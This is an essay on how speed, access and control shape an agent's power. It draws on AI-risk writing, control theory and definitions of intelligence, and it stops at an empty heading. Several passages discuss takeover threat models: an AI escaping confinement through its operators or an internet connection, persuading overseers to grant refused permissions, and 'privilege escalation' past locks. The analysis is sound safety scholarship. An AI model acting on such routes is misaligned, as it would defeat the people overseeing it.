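# What determines an agent's ability to achieve its goals: speed, access and control

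## What speed, access and control mean for an agent

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Some agents get much more of what they want than others. They may think faster, choose better, have more money, or hold a key that others lack. Debates about artificial intelligence (AI) often focus on speed, because software might come to think far faster than any human. But an agent that thinks a thousand times faster than another might get a great deal more of what it wants, about twice as much, or nothing extra. Which of these happens depends in large part on things other than its thinking.

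Speed is the number of steps of thought an agent completes per unit of outside time. If a woman cooking dinner for forty people could think faster, she might plan the menu in a minute instead of an evening, but the guests would eat hardly any earlier because the meat needs four hours in the oven. Roasting is the bottleneck, the step whose pace limits the whole process. Compute is the total amount of computation available, which can go into faster thought, longer thought or more copies of the thinker. A cook gets something like it from a free week for planning, or from three friends who plan with her. Skill is how good an agent's choices are when speed, resources and available actions stay the same. A more skilful cook, with the same evening and the same kitchen, picks a stew that will keep if guests are late. Resources are whatever an agent can spend or use up, such as money, ingredients,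 helpers' hours and compute.

However quickly a cook can plan a dinner, she can do little without a key to the hall where she will serve it. Access means the tools, permissions and standing that let an agent act in a domain, a part of the world where its choices can change something. The key lets her use the kitchen, which adds to her affordances, the actions available to her in her present situation. Control is how far an agent's actions determine the outcome despite disturbances and opponents. If the cook has a gas ring in reserve, a power cut won't ruin the meal. Oversight is other parties' ability to watch, limit or stop the agent. If the hall committee cancels the booking on Saturday morning, she can't serve the dinner there, however fast she plans. Power is what an agent can bring about given all of these factors and other people's cooperation. Writers disagree about how to define intelligence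 and power, but these working definitions keep the different causes separate.

For the narrow question of how much sooner a job gets done, there is a formula. Let $f$ be the share of the job's time that goes on thinking, and let the agent think $s$ times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If thinking takes half the time a job needs, thinking a thousand times faster makes the job just under twice as fast. If thinking takes 99% of the time, the same speedup makes the job about 91 times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. The law covers only time, so it leaves out access. An agent without the key it needs can't do the job, however large the speedup in its thinking, $s$, is.

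### Why speed became the usual example

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished three forms that greater-than-human intelligence could take. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains quality by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee with a thousand times longer to think, for example,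 would presumably still not do algebra.

The three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, so they differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach. Bostrom argues that their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually build the others. For example, a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one.

Speed is the easiest of the three to illustrate, because anybody can imagine being themselves in a world that has slowed down. Thought experiments about minds running 10,000 times faster start from that picture. Multiplying speed also has a clear meaning. Grace notes that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas it is not obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would mean. Computer hardware seemed to make large speedups possible. Bostrom writes in his chapter that digital components run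 ten million times faster than neurons.

### Clock rate and thinking speed

That multiplier comes from comparing a chip's clock speed with the firing rate of synapses. A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models, has a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Synapses in the brain typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, so the GPU's rate is at least ten million times higher. Ege Erdil, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, recalls that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used these rates in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and argues that the comparison is misleading.

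But very little happens in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, reaching the nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and reaching the next one takes 200 to 350. A language model does most of its work by multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Each multiplication takes the A100 at least 4.5 microseconds or so, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100. A typical large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen one after the other. At 100 microseconds each, those 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds and produce a single token, the word or piece of a word that the model adds to its text at each step. The model can therefore produce about 50 tokens a second in sequence. Each token takes some 28 million ticks at the A100's clock rate, which removes most of the ten-million-fold lead.

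Better thinking also tends to take longer per step. Erdil points out that GPT-4 took longer over each token than the weaker GPT-3.5, and that ranking minds by their rate of output would put a pocket calculator above both. Er (2026), writing for the chip maker Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, explains that larger models respond more slowly because they need more computation and more movement of data.

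Several readers of Erdil's essay partly defended the clock comparison. One noted that a desktop processor gives off around 1,000 watts of heat per cubic centimetre and a brain about a hundredth of a watt, which suggests that the brain's computation could run much faster once somebody knows how to put it on silicon. Another, an engineer who works on AI chips, estimated that hardware with a dedicated circuit for every connection in a network could run about a million times faster than a brain, at enormous expense. Erdil replied that a single chip with as many circuits as the brain has operations per second would cover about two square kilometres, and that the time light takes to cross it would limit the clock to roughly 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer would have used thousands of small chips instead. These arguments don't make the original calculation valid, but they do mean that the figure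 of 50 tokens a second reflected particular chips rather than a fundamental limit.

Models have since passed it. The table gives output speeds that Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* recorded in autumn 2026, and the top speed of a special service described in OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). The last column uses Erdil's rough conversion of 50 tokens to 20 words. A common rule of thumb, three words to every four tokens, would nearly double the figures in that column.

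| Model | Tokens per second | Words per second (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 32 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh) | 63 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 79 | 32 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 83 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 97 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 300 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | 665 |

A fast typist writes about one word a second, and an adult reading silently reads about four. So most of the leading models write roughly 25 to 40 times faster than a fast typist and several times faster than an adult reads. This is a large advantage, but far smaller than a factor of ten million. Typing speed is also a poor measure of how fast people think, since they never write down much of what they think.

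Tokens per second also doesn't show how much thinking goes into an answer. In Artificial Analysis' figures, Claude Opus 5.5 on its lowest effort setting starts to answer after about 5 seconds and scores 35 on the firm's intelligence index. On the highest setting it starts after nearly 11 minutes and scores 58. The output rates are similar, at 80 and 97 tokens a second. The higher score came from using more compute to think for longer. A later edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* replaces tokens per second with minutes per task, which is probably closer to what a user cares about. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 takes 41.5 minutes per task and scores 65, while GPT-6.2 Astra takes 14.1 minutes and scores 62.

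Erdil prefers to compare thinking speed by throughput, the total arithmetic a system does in a given time, and puts the brain at about $10^{15}$ operations a second. One objection is that this number is a guess about what happens inside the brain, and a process that needs fewer operations might produce the same thoughts. One of Erdil's readers proposed comparing how long two systems take on the hardest tasks that both can do, and judged the models of the time to be 10 to 100 times faster than people on that test. This seems the better test for an agent with a goal, because it holds the quality of the work roughly fixed. Erdil agreed that AIs can think faster than humans, but thought that the models of the time did not, if the quality of their thinking counted as well as its rate.

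The clearest example of a difference in speed alone is the same model running at two speeds, which companies now sell. OpenAI offered selected customers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times its standard speed. Anthropic advertises a fast mode for *Claude Fable 5.2* that is up to 2.5 times faster, at double the price per token.

### One fast mind or many copies

A chip that takes 20 milliseconds to generate a token can work on many users' requests in the same 20 milliseconds. Parallel capacity is therefore much easier to get than serial speed, which is how fast a single train of thought advances when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

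Serial speed matters most when work is a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. An AI agent plans, acts, checks the result, corrects it and tries again. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026) explains that each call to the model waits for the last one to finish, so the delays add up. Running a thousand copies of the agent cannot shorten such a chain. Amdahl's law applies to copies as well, with $f$ now the share of the work that can be divided and $s$ the number of copies. If 95% of a job can be divided, a thousand copies finish it a little under 20 times sooner, even if they spend no time communicating.

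Copies of an agent can achieve a lot when the work can be divided. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, in the Hindustan Times, reports Anthropic's account of an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder. If all thousand were busy throughout, a single agent at the same speed would have needed about 22 years. An agent a thousand times faster could in principle have done the work alone in eight days. Customers can get a thousand copies by paying for them, but nobody sells an agent that fast, and OpenAI's 14-fold speed-up was a limited preview.

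Grace suspects that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, since it can do the parts in turn and doesn't have to brief colleagues. A collective might do better where variety helps, because its members have different knowledge and habits of mind, though a single fast mind might also try different approaches at different times. Copies also have an advantage over a fast mind with one body when the work is physical. A thousand copies with a thousand bodies can be in a thousand places at once, though much of that advantage comes from the extra bodies.

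How much extra minds help science is an old puzzle. In the discussion under Grace's guide, a commenter called PhilGoetz used four lists of important advances to calculate that the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. PhilGoetz blamed organisation, arguing that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what its members produce. A physicist who had worked on graphene, the one-atom-thick form of carbon, answered that the easy experiments had run out. The first graphene paper needed a flake, a few wires and a good idea, while a publishable experiment some years later needed a stack of flawless layers that was very hard to build. The physicist added that if organisation were the whole problem, science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without slowing down, which is hard to believe. A single fast mind would avoid the organisational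 problem but would still face the harder experiments.

### From fast thought to great power

These distinctions matter because in some threat models, accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, power follows almost directly from thinking. Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence* (not the later book of the same name), attributes humanity's dominant position to its brains and calls brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization". If that is right, thinking is the bottleneck for nearly everything, $f$ is close to 1, and a much faster thinker gains a growing lead over everyone else. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an "intelligence explosion" in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

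The inference needs a second premise, that an agent can get whatever it lacks at the start by thinking. This is partly true, since people do talk their way into buildings and earn the money they need, and Bostrom makes a similar point about indirect reach. But persuading people and earning money both take other people's time, and other people can refuse.

Critics question whether faster thinking leads to faster results. Erdil writes that people who expect fast AI to speed up history have a harder case to make than they suppose. The chip engineer who thought a millionfold speed-up possible also thought it mostly useless to a robot, because its limbs cannot move that fast and its camera needs time to gather light for each frame. The engineer expected the physical world to limit research at far smaller speed-ups. A reader who defended fast AI expects an AI to someday found and run a company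 10 to 100 times faster than a good human founder, from reading up on tax law to shortlisting offices, but even this reader makes an exception for when the AI has to wait for other people.

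## Definitions of capability, intelligence and power

The dispute about fast thinkers is partly about what "capability" means. A skilled cook who is locked out of the dining hall is still capable if capability means choosing actions well, but not if it means getting dinner on the table. Definitions differ in what they hold fixed. Under some, every agent has the same actions and the same time to think, while under others, a difference in tools or position counts as a difference in the agent.

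### Intelligence as performance in many environments

The best-known formal definition of intelligence comes from the AI researchers Legg and Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed definitions by psychologists and computer scientists into one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this definition mathematically.

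In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well the agent is doing, and the agent then chooses an action from a fixed list, such as left, right, up and down. In one of their examples, a player guesses each round whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds and earns an average of 50 cents a round.

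The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule giving the probability of each action after any history. $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and $\mu$ is one of these environments. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. $\Upsilon$ is the weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards over all environments in $E$.

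The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats their work as a conscientious attempt at a definition but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter admit that the ranking of agents can change with the programming language used to measure length, and that nobody can compute $K$ exactly. Still, some of the rankings are sensible. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, while a crude program that tries actions and remembers which ones worked scores higher.

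The set-up fixes the list of actions, and no agent can add to it. In the coin game, for example, no player can turn a coin over. Legg and Hutter describe a perfect agent called AIXI, which weighs every possible environment and every possible future before each move. No real computer could run it, and on fair coins it would also average 50 cents a round. A player who could touch the coins might win a dollar every time, but that would be a different environment, in which every other agent could touch them too. So the formula measures something close to skill, averaged over a huge number of environments.

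The formula has no term for speed either. The environment does not change until the agent acts, however long that takes. Speed could matter only indirectly, if a slow agent ran out of time and had to send a worse answer. An agent does score higher for learning from few observations, but the formula counts rounds rather than seconds.

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if limits on computation are unavoidable, the definition need not mention them. If some discovery removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting enormously powerful machines were intelligent. And a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This seems right about the word "intelligence", but it also means that we can't infer from a high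 score whether an agent would finish in time.

### Optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure starts from results. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and counts those that are at least as good as the one it got. If there are $N$ equally likely outcomes and $n$ of them are at least that good, the agent has exerted

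$$\log_2 \frac{N}{n} \text{ bits}$$

of optimization. The idea is to measure how small a target the agent hit, compared with what would happen if nobody were steering.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely outcomes. If an agent reaches the tenth best, a random draw would do at least as well one time in a hundred, so the agent scores $\log_2(100)$, or about 6.6 bits. Reaching the best would score about 10 bits. If the agent lacks the access it needs for any of the top 39, the best it can reach is the fortieth, which scores $\log_2(25)$, or about 4.6 bits. Thinking faster might get it there in a second instead of a year, but wouldn't raise its maximum score. A slower, less skilled agent that has the missing access and reaches the thirtieth outcome by chance scores higher, at about 5.1 bits.

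One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that games range from roulette, where intelligence doesn't help, through blackjack, where it helps a little, to chess, and asked how the calculation changes when a domain makes some desirable outcomes impossible. The answer depends on which outcomes one counts. If the 39 unreachable ones are excluded, the locked-out agent has reached the best of 961, and its score rises to 9.9 bits for the same result. Excluding them brings the score closer to measuring skill alone, rather than a mix of skill and access. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this choice explicit by specifying a set of actions, a set of outcomes and a default, which can be what would happen if the agent did nothing.

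The score also doesn't measure how hard an outcome was to find. Another reader, Toby, gave the example of two ways to fill a file of 10 million bits. Making every bit the same produces one of only two such files among $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ possibilities, so it scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. Writing a pleasant song in MP3 format is far harder but scores less, because many more files would qualify. Yudkowsky replied, in the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), that the uniform file would be harder for something that guessed at random, and that people find it easy only because they see the short program at once.

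An early commenter on the measure, apparently Robin Hanson, asked what distinguished it from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means steering well in many kinds of situation while using few resources. He does not equate it with bits, and had suggested dividing the bits by the resources spent. Hanson thought the division made little sense and proposed a production function instead, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input.

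Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that dividing optimization power by resources was a naive way to measure intelligence. Suppose one mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same, but an 80-bit result is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one, and the second mind is probably much better designed. He settled for ranking minds that have the same resources, which may leave some pairs unranked. This still lets him rank human engineers above natural selection, a comparison that mattered to him. Natural selection has made impressive things, but he argues that engineers with its 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments would have done overwhelmingly better.

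Hanson's approach seems the more useful of the two for measuring the value of speed, because it lets one raise a single input, hold the others fixed and see how much the outcome improves. For the agent stuck at the fortieth outcome, more speed adds nothing to the score, but gaining the missing access could add up to 5.3 bits.

### Capability that lies partly outside the agent

Philosophers who write about ability distinguish general from specific abilities, and the distinction fits the locked-out agent well. A pianist on a train has the general ability to play a sonata, because she has learned it and her hands work, but she lacks the specific ability to play it now because there is no piano. The specific ability requires both the general ability and an opportunity to use it. Legg and Hutter's formula is an attempt to measure a very broad general ability. Yudkowsky's bits, with every outcome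 counted, measure what an agent achieved with the opportunities it had.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree: affordances (opportunities to act), goal-directedness and intelligence. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others and acting on that preference. Intelligence means acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it. The paper illustrates affordances with a patient who has locked-in syndrome, a paralysis that leaves the mind awake. Such a patient may be very intelligent but has zero affordances and so cannot act on the world.

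Most people with locked-in syndrome can still move their eyes. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a whole book by blinking one eyelid while an assistant read out the alphabet. The work was extremely slow, but he needed only one way to signal to a person willing to help. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system confined to a sealed-off computer similarly has some affordances, because it can communicate with its operators, and that an internet connection adds many more. They note that the head of an organisation could now do the job entirely remotely.

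Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they worry about, so removing any one would prevent most of the ways people might lose control of it. But the pillars are not independent. Bengio and colleagues also say that skills such as persuasion and hacking give an AI a wider range of actions. Yudkowsky likewise wants a definition that gives credit for what he calls the creative shortcut, such as taking the opponent's queen off the board when no rule forbids it. An agent's affordances therefore depend partly on what it is clever enough to notice, and a fixed list of actions leaves this out.

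In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and set intelligence aside. They argue that what matters about AI is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Humans today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to knowledge, tools and technology. In their account, the danger from AI is that growing capability leads to growing power, and power leads to loss of control. Many people who worry about superintelligence assume that nobody can stop capability from leading to power, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to limit how much power a capable system gets.

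Their comparison with early humans can only show that tools matter, because brains have stayed roughly the same while tools have changed. Bostrom compares humans with chimpanzees, whose brains differ from ours, which suggests that a species without the right sort of brain never develops the tools. The two comparisons are compatible, because people invented the technology by thinking, over thousands of years and with a great deal of trial and error, and any one person today inherits nearly all of it.

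Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines beat humans at chess because humans are slow, but say that most areas do not require fast reactions or long high-speed calculations. For tasks that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and control the rest themselves. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They write that these limits "are (and should be)" external, which is both a description and a recommendation. When the limit is a permission the system lacks, it lasts only as long as people refuse to grant that permission.

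Rivals are another factor outside the agent. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats an agent's influence on the future as depending both on the size of its abilities and resources and on how they compare with those of agents who want something else. If two competing firms both start to think ten times faster, neither gains on the other, though both may solve their engineering problems sooner. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to bargaining. Two countries that can each destroy the other have good reason to keep the peace. If one finds a way to win with near certainty, the other's weapons no longer protect it, even though it has as many as before.

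### Patel's argument about Stalin

If capability includes office, tools and the weakness of one's rivals, then calling it intelligence has strange implications. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concludes that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, and that it is really a definition of power.

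A narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, avoids this result. But under that definition, the most intelligent people, such as physicists, are not the most powerful. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong idea about power because their designers meant them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, power depends more on having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government he heads legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

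Patel concludes from this that developers make AI models smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, but that getting better at those tasks is not strongly correlated with gaining power. Patel does not deny that an AI could seek power, or that software could have whatever skills Trump has, but expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

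The Stalin example doesn't work against Legg and Hutter's actual definition, which would put Stalin and a rival through the same long list of situations and compare their totals. A dictator can have dams built, bombs designed and films recut, but he gets all these results from one position, and in most of the situations on the list Stalin would not have a secret police.

They also separate intelligence from success in any one case. In another of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks a player about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player wins each note by saying yes, until saying yes to the thirteenth gets the player shot. Yes was still the intelligent choice given what the player knew, and a less intelligent player who said no to the thirteenth note was just lucky. Patel's criticism does apply to the looser practice of judging people's intelligence by how much they get.

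Intelligence can strongly influence who gains power even though geniuses are rare in high office. Suppose intelligence and power both follow a bell curve in a population of a million people, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The most powerful person will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in power, but only about 2.4 in intelligence. That person is more intelligent than 99% of the population, yet more than 7,000 people are more intelligent still. The correlation is invented for this example and is not evidence about real leaders, but a strong influence will produce this pattern whenever other factors, such as charisma, ambition, luck and family, also matter.

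*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* offers another reply, that skill can win access. The essay describes much of human power as "keyholder" power, which people gain by filling the world with locks to which they are the key. A rich man controls his fortune because banks respond to his password and signature, and a promised king rules because he inherited the right token. The essay treats intelligence as the ability to get through locks that nobody meant to open for you. Its title comes from computer security, where privilege escalation means gaining permissions beyond those one was given.

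The essay suggests that in most situations power grows roughly in proportion to the power one already has. If so, of two equally skilful people, the one who starts with ten times as much power will stay ten times ahead. A sufficiently clever newcomer might jump the gap, and the essay treats it as a serious possibility that a superintelligence could do so by inventing new technology. But it suggests that probably no individual has made such a large and rapid jump since humans began to allocate resources by privilege. It also suggests that world leaders may underrate such a jump because they know keyholder power well, while self-taught outsiders may overrate it.

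A reader of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the gap between physicists and presidents may be unique to humans. The people who understand physics are usually not the people who can command a crowd, and a society has to bring them together. An AI might combine both kinds of understanding and run as thousands of near-identical copies with the same goals. If the copies cooperated, this would answer Patel's point about coordination. The copies would still start without the legitimacy that makes strangers follow a president's orders, and would have to earn it, buy it or act without it.

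### Disagreements about words and disagreements about facts

Patel could agree with Legg and Hutter about everything Stalin did and still use the word "intelligent" differently. Yudkowsky counts efficiency as part of intelligence, so he would consider a mind less intelligent if it needed a vast computer to match a person. Legg and Hutter would not, but all three could still expect the mind to do the same things.

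Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help. This is also partly a matter of definition, since it credits every improvement in AI to the people who use it. But whether the person still adds anything is a factual question. They concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they expected few other real-world tasks to be like this. Mathematics now looks like a large exception, since AI systems are proving results that mathematicians had failed to prove for years.

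How easily skill turns into access is also an empirical question, and probably the most important one. Hanson's method suggests studying it by comparing people or programs that start in the same position but differ in skill, and measuring the new permissions, allies and funds they gain. The answer will differ between domains. For example, a clever argument may persuade someone to open a locked door, but it would not decrypt a file without the key.

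Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI that wants a permission its operators have good reason to refuse would be about as likely to get it as a skilled human con artist. Otherwise, the AI could change some of the limits they consider external to the system by persuading the people who maintain them.

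## How control theory limits the value of speed

Control theory is the branch of engineering about keeping something in a desired state, such as a room at 20 degrees, an aircraft level or a stick upright on a palm. The controller is whatever does the steering, for example a thermostat, an autopilot or a person. The theory treats delay, force and information as separate quantities, so one can vary each on its own, as Hanson's production function requires. Several results in control theory hold however fast or clever the controller is.

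### Responses and options

The psychiatrist Ross Ashby described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. In the version that Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, analyses, a disturbance picks a row. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different results. With $r$ disturbances and $c$ responses,

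$$\text{number of different outcomes} \ \ge\ \frac{r}{c}$$

To repeat an outcome, the regulator has to use a different column for each row, so with three columns it can get the same outcome in at most three rows. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, at least 4 different outcomes therefore remain. If only one of them is acceptable, the regulator can cope with at most 3 of the 12 disturbances. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and also wrote it as $V_O \ge V_D - V_R$, where the terms are the logarithms of the numbers of outcomes, disturbances and responses.

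Extra speed cannot lower this minimum, because the regulator in Ashby's game already sees each disturbance before responding and has unlimited time to respond. A real regulator may do worse if it responds too late.

The assumption that no outcome repeats within a column matters. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so the butler needs only two drinks to be ready for any of the three. If each outcome can appear up to $k$ times in a column, the minimum number of distinct outcomes falls to $r/(kc)$, where $r$ is the number of disturbances and $c$ the number of responses. For 12 disturbances, 3 responses and $k=2$, the minimum is 2. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short restatement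 of Ashby's result, calls this effect buffering. A tortoise's shell is a buffer because it makes many different blows equally harmless.

In another exercise, a general faces ten enemy divisions, and describing what each one does would take a million bits a day. (A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) His ten signallers can send him a total of 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million needed, and he can dictate 360,000 bits of orders. If he thought a hundred times faster, he would still receive the same messages, and he would dictate no more unless he also spoke faster. A real general doesn't need to respond to the many enemy movements that make no difference to the battle, but he does need to hear about the ones that matter.

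Empowerment measures what an agent's options can bring about. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings. Channel capacity is the most information that a sender can get through a channel each time they use it. Here the actions are the signals and the agent's surroundings are the channel:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

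$A$ is the action, $S'$ is what the agent observes afterwards, and $I(A;S')$ is the number of bits of information each gives about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. If each action's result is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same state (*Efficient Empowerment*, 2015).

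The formula for empowerment does not include speed of thought. It measures what an agent could do, whether or not the agent would ever think of doing it, so two cooks with the same access to the same kitchen have the same empowerment even if one takes much longer to plan a meal. Speed of action can matter, though. Over $T$ steps with $|A|$ actions to choose from, empowerment is at most $T\log_2|A|$ bits, so an agent that can take twice as many steps in an hour may have up to twice the empowerment over that hour, provided its surroundings respond to each step.

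An agent can have many options and still be unable to get what it wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work for a person. The first is a board of seven switches. The person can flip one switch or none on each of three turns, which makes 512 possible histories, or 9 bits, but the switches don't help with any of the person's four possible goals. The second set always lets the person reach whichever goal they have, but it allows only 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches.

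### The information a controller needs

A kitchen timer turns the oven off after an hour whatever has happened to the meat, while a thermostat measures the temperature and responds to it. Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control, and the measuring and responding is feedback. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much feedback can add. The more careful version in their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, is

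$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

$\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is how many bits of uncertainty about the system a controller with feedback removes. $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the most that any of its actions could remove without a measurement, from any starting situation. $I(X;C)$ is the information the controller has gathered about the system's state. So each bit the controller gathers lets it remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

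Their simplest example amounts to a coin under a cup. A player who wants heads may turn the coin over or leave it alone. Without looking, the player gets heads half the time under any strategy. One look provides one bit of information, which is enough to get heads every time. If the cup is cloudy and the player misreads the coin one time in ten, the look provides about 0.53 bits, and the player can get heads at most nine times in ten. More time to think would not improve on that. But a player who was allowed to swap the coin for a two-headed one would get heads every time without looking.

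The proof assumes a fixed set of actions. It also concerns only uncertainty, and Touchette and Lloyd note that reducing uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for control. If the coin always ends up tails, no uncertainty remains, but the player still loses. Touchette and Lloyd also derive a continuous-time version, which uses rates instead of amounts. Speed matters in this version because a controller that measures more often may gather more bits per second, if the extra measurements contain new information.

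A system that drifts away from its target needs a steady supply of information. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, study the equation

$$X_{n+1} = aX_n + Z_n - U_n$$

$X_n$ is the distance from the target at step $n$, $a \ge 1$ is the factor by which the distance grows if nobody intervenes, $Z_n$ is a random disturbance and $U_n$ is the controller's correction. At each step the controller receives one message from a list of $M$ possible messages, and this is all it learns about the system. They prove that the smallest list that will keep the system stable has

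$$M = \lfloor a \rfloor + 1$$

messages, where $\lfloor a \rfloor$ is $a$ rounded down. If the number of possible messages can vary from step to step, $\log_2 a$ bits per step are enough on average.

This is because each step stretches the range of places where the system might be by a factor of $a$, and a message cuts that range into at most $M$ parts. The range can shrink only if $M$ is larger than $a$. For $a = 1.5$, two messages, such as "left of the target" and "right of the target", can keep the system within about 4 of the target if no disturbance is larger than 1. For $a = 3$, the controller needs four messages, or two bits per step.

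This is a case of the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that when a system can drift in several independent ways, the logarithms of the growth factors add up. The formula applies to linear systems, in which doubling the distance doubles the drift. Other systems are harder to analyse. Better software does not overcome limits of this kind. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) derives related limits on how well feedback can damp disturbances. These limits apply to any controller that cannot see the future, including one that learns.

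Kostina and colleagues don't limit the size of the correction $U_n$, so the controller can respond to a very large shock with a very large correction. They also extend their result to systems with a constant delay, so a late correction can still work if it can be as large as necessary.

### Delay against force

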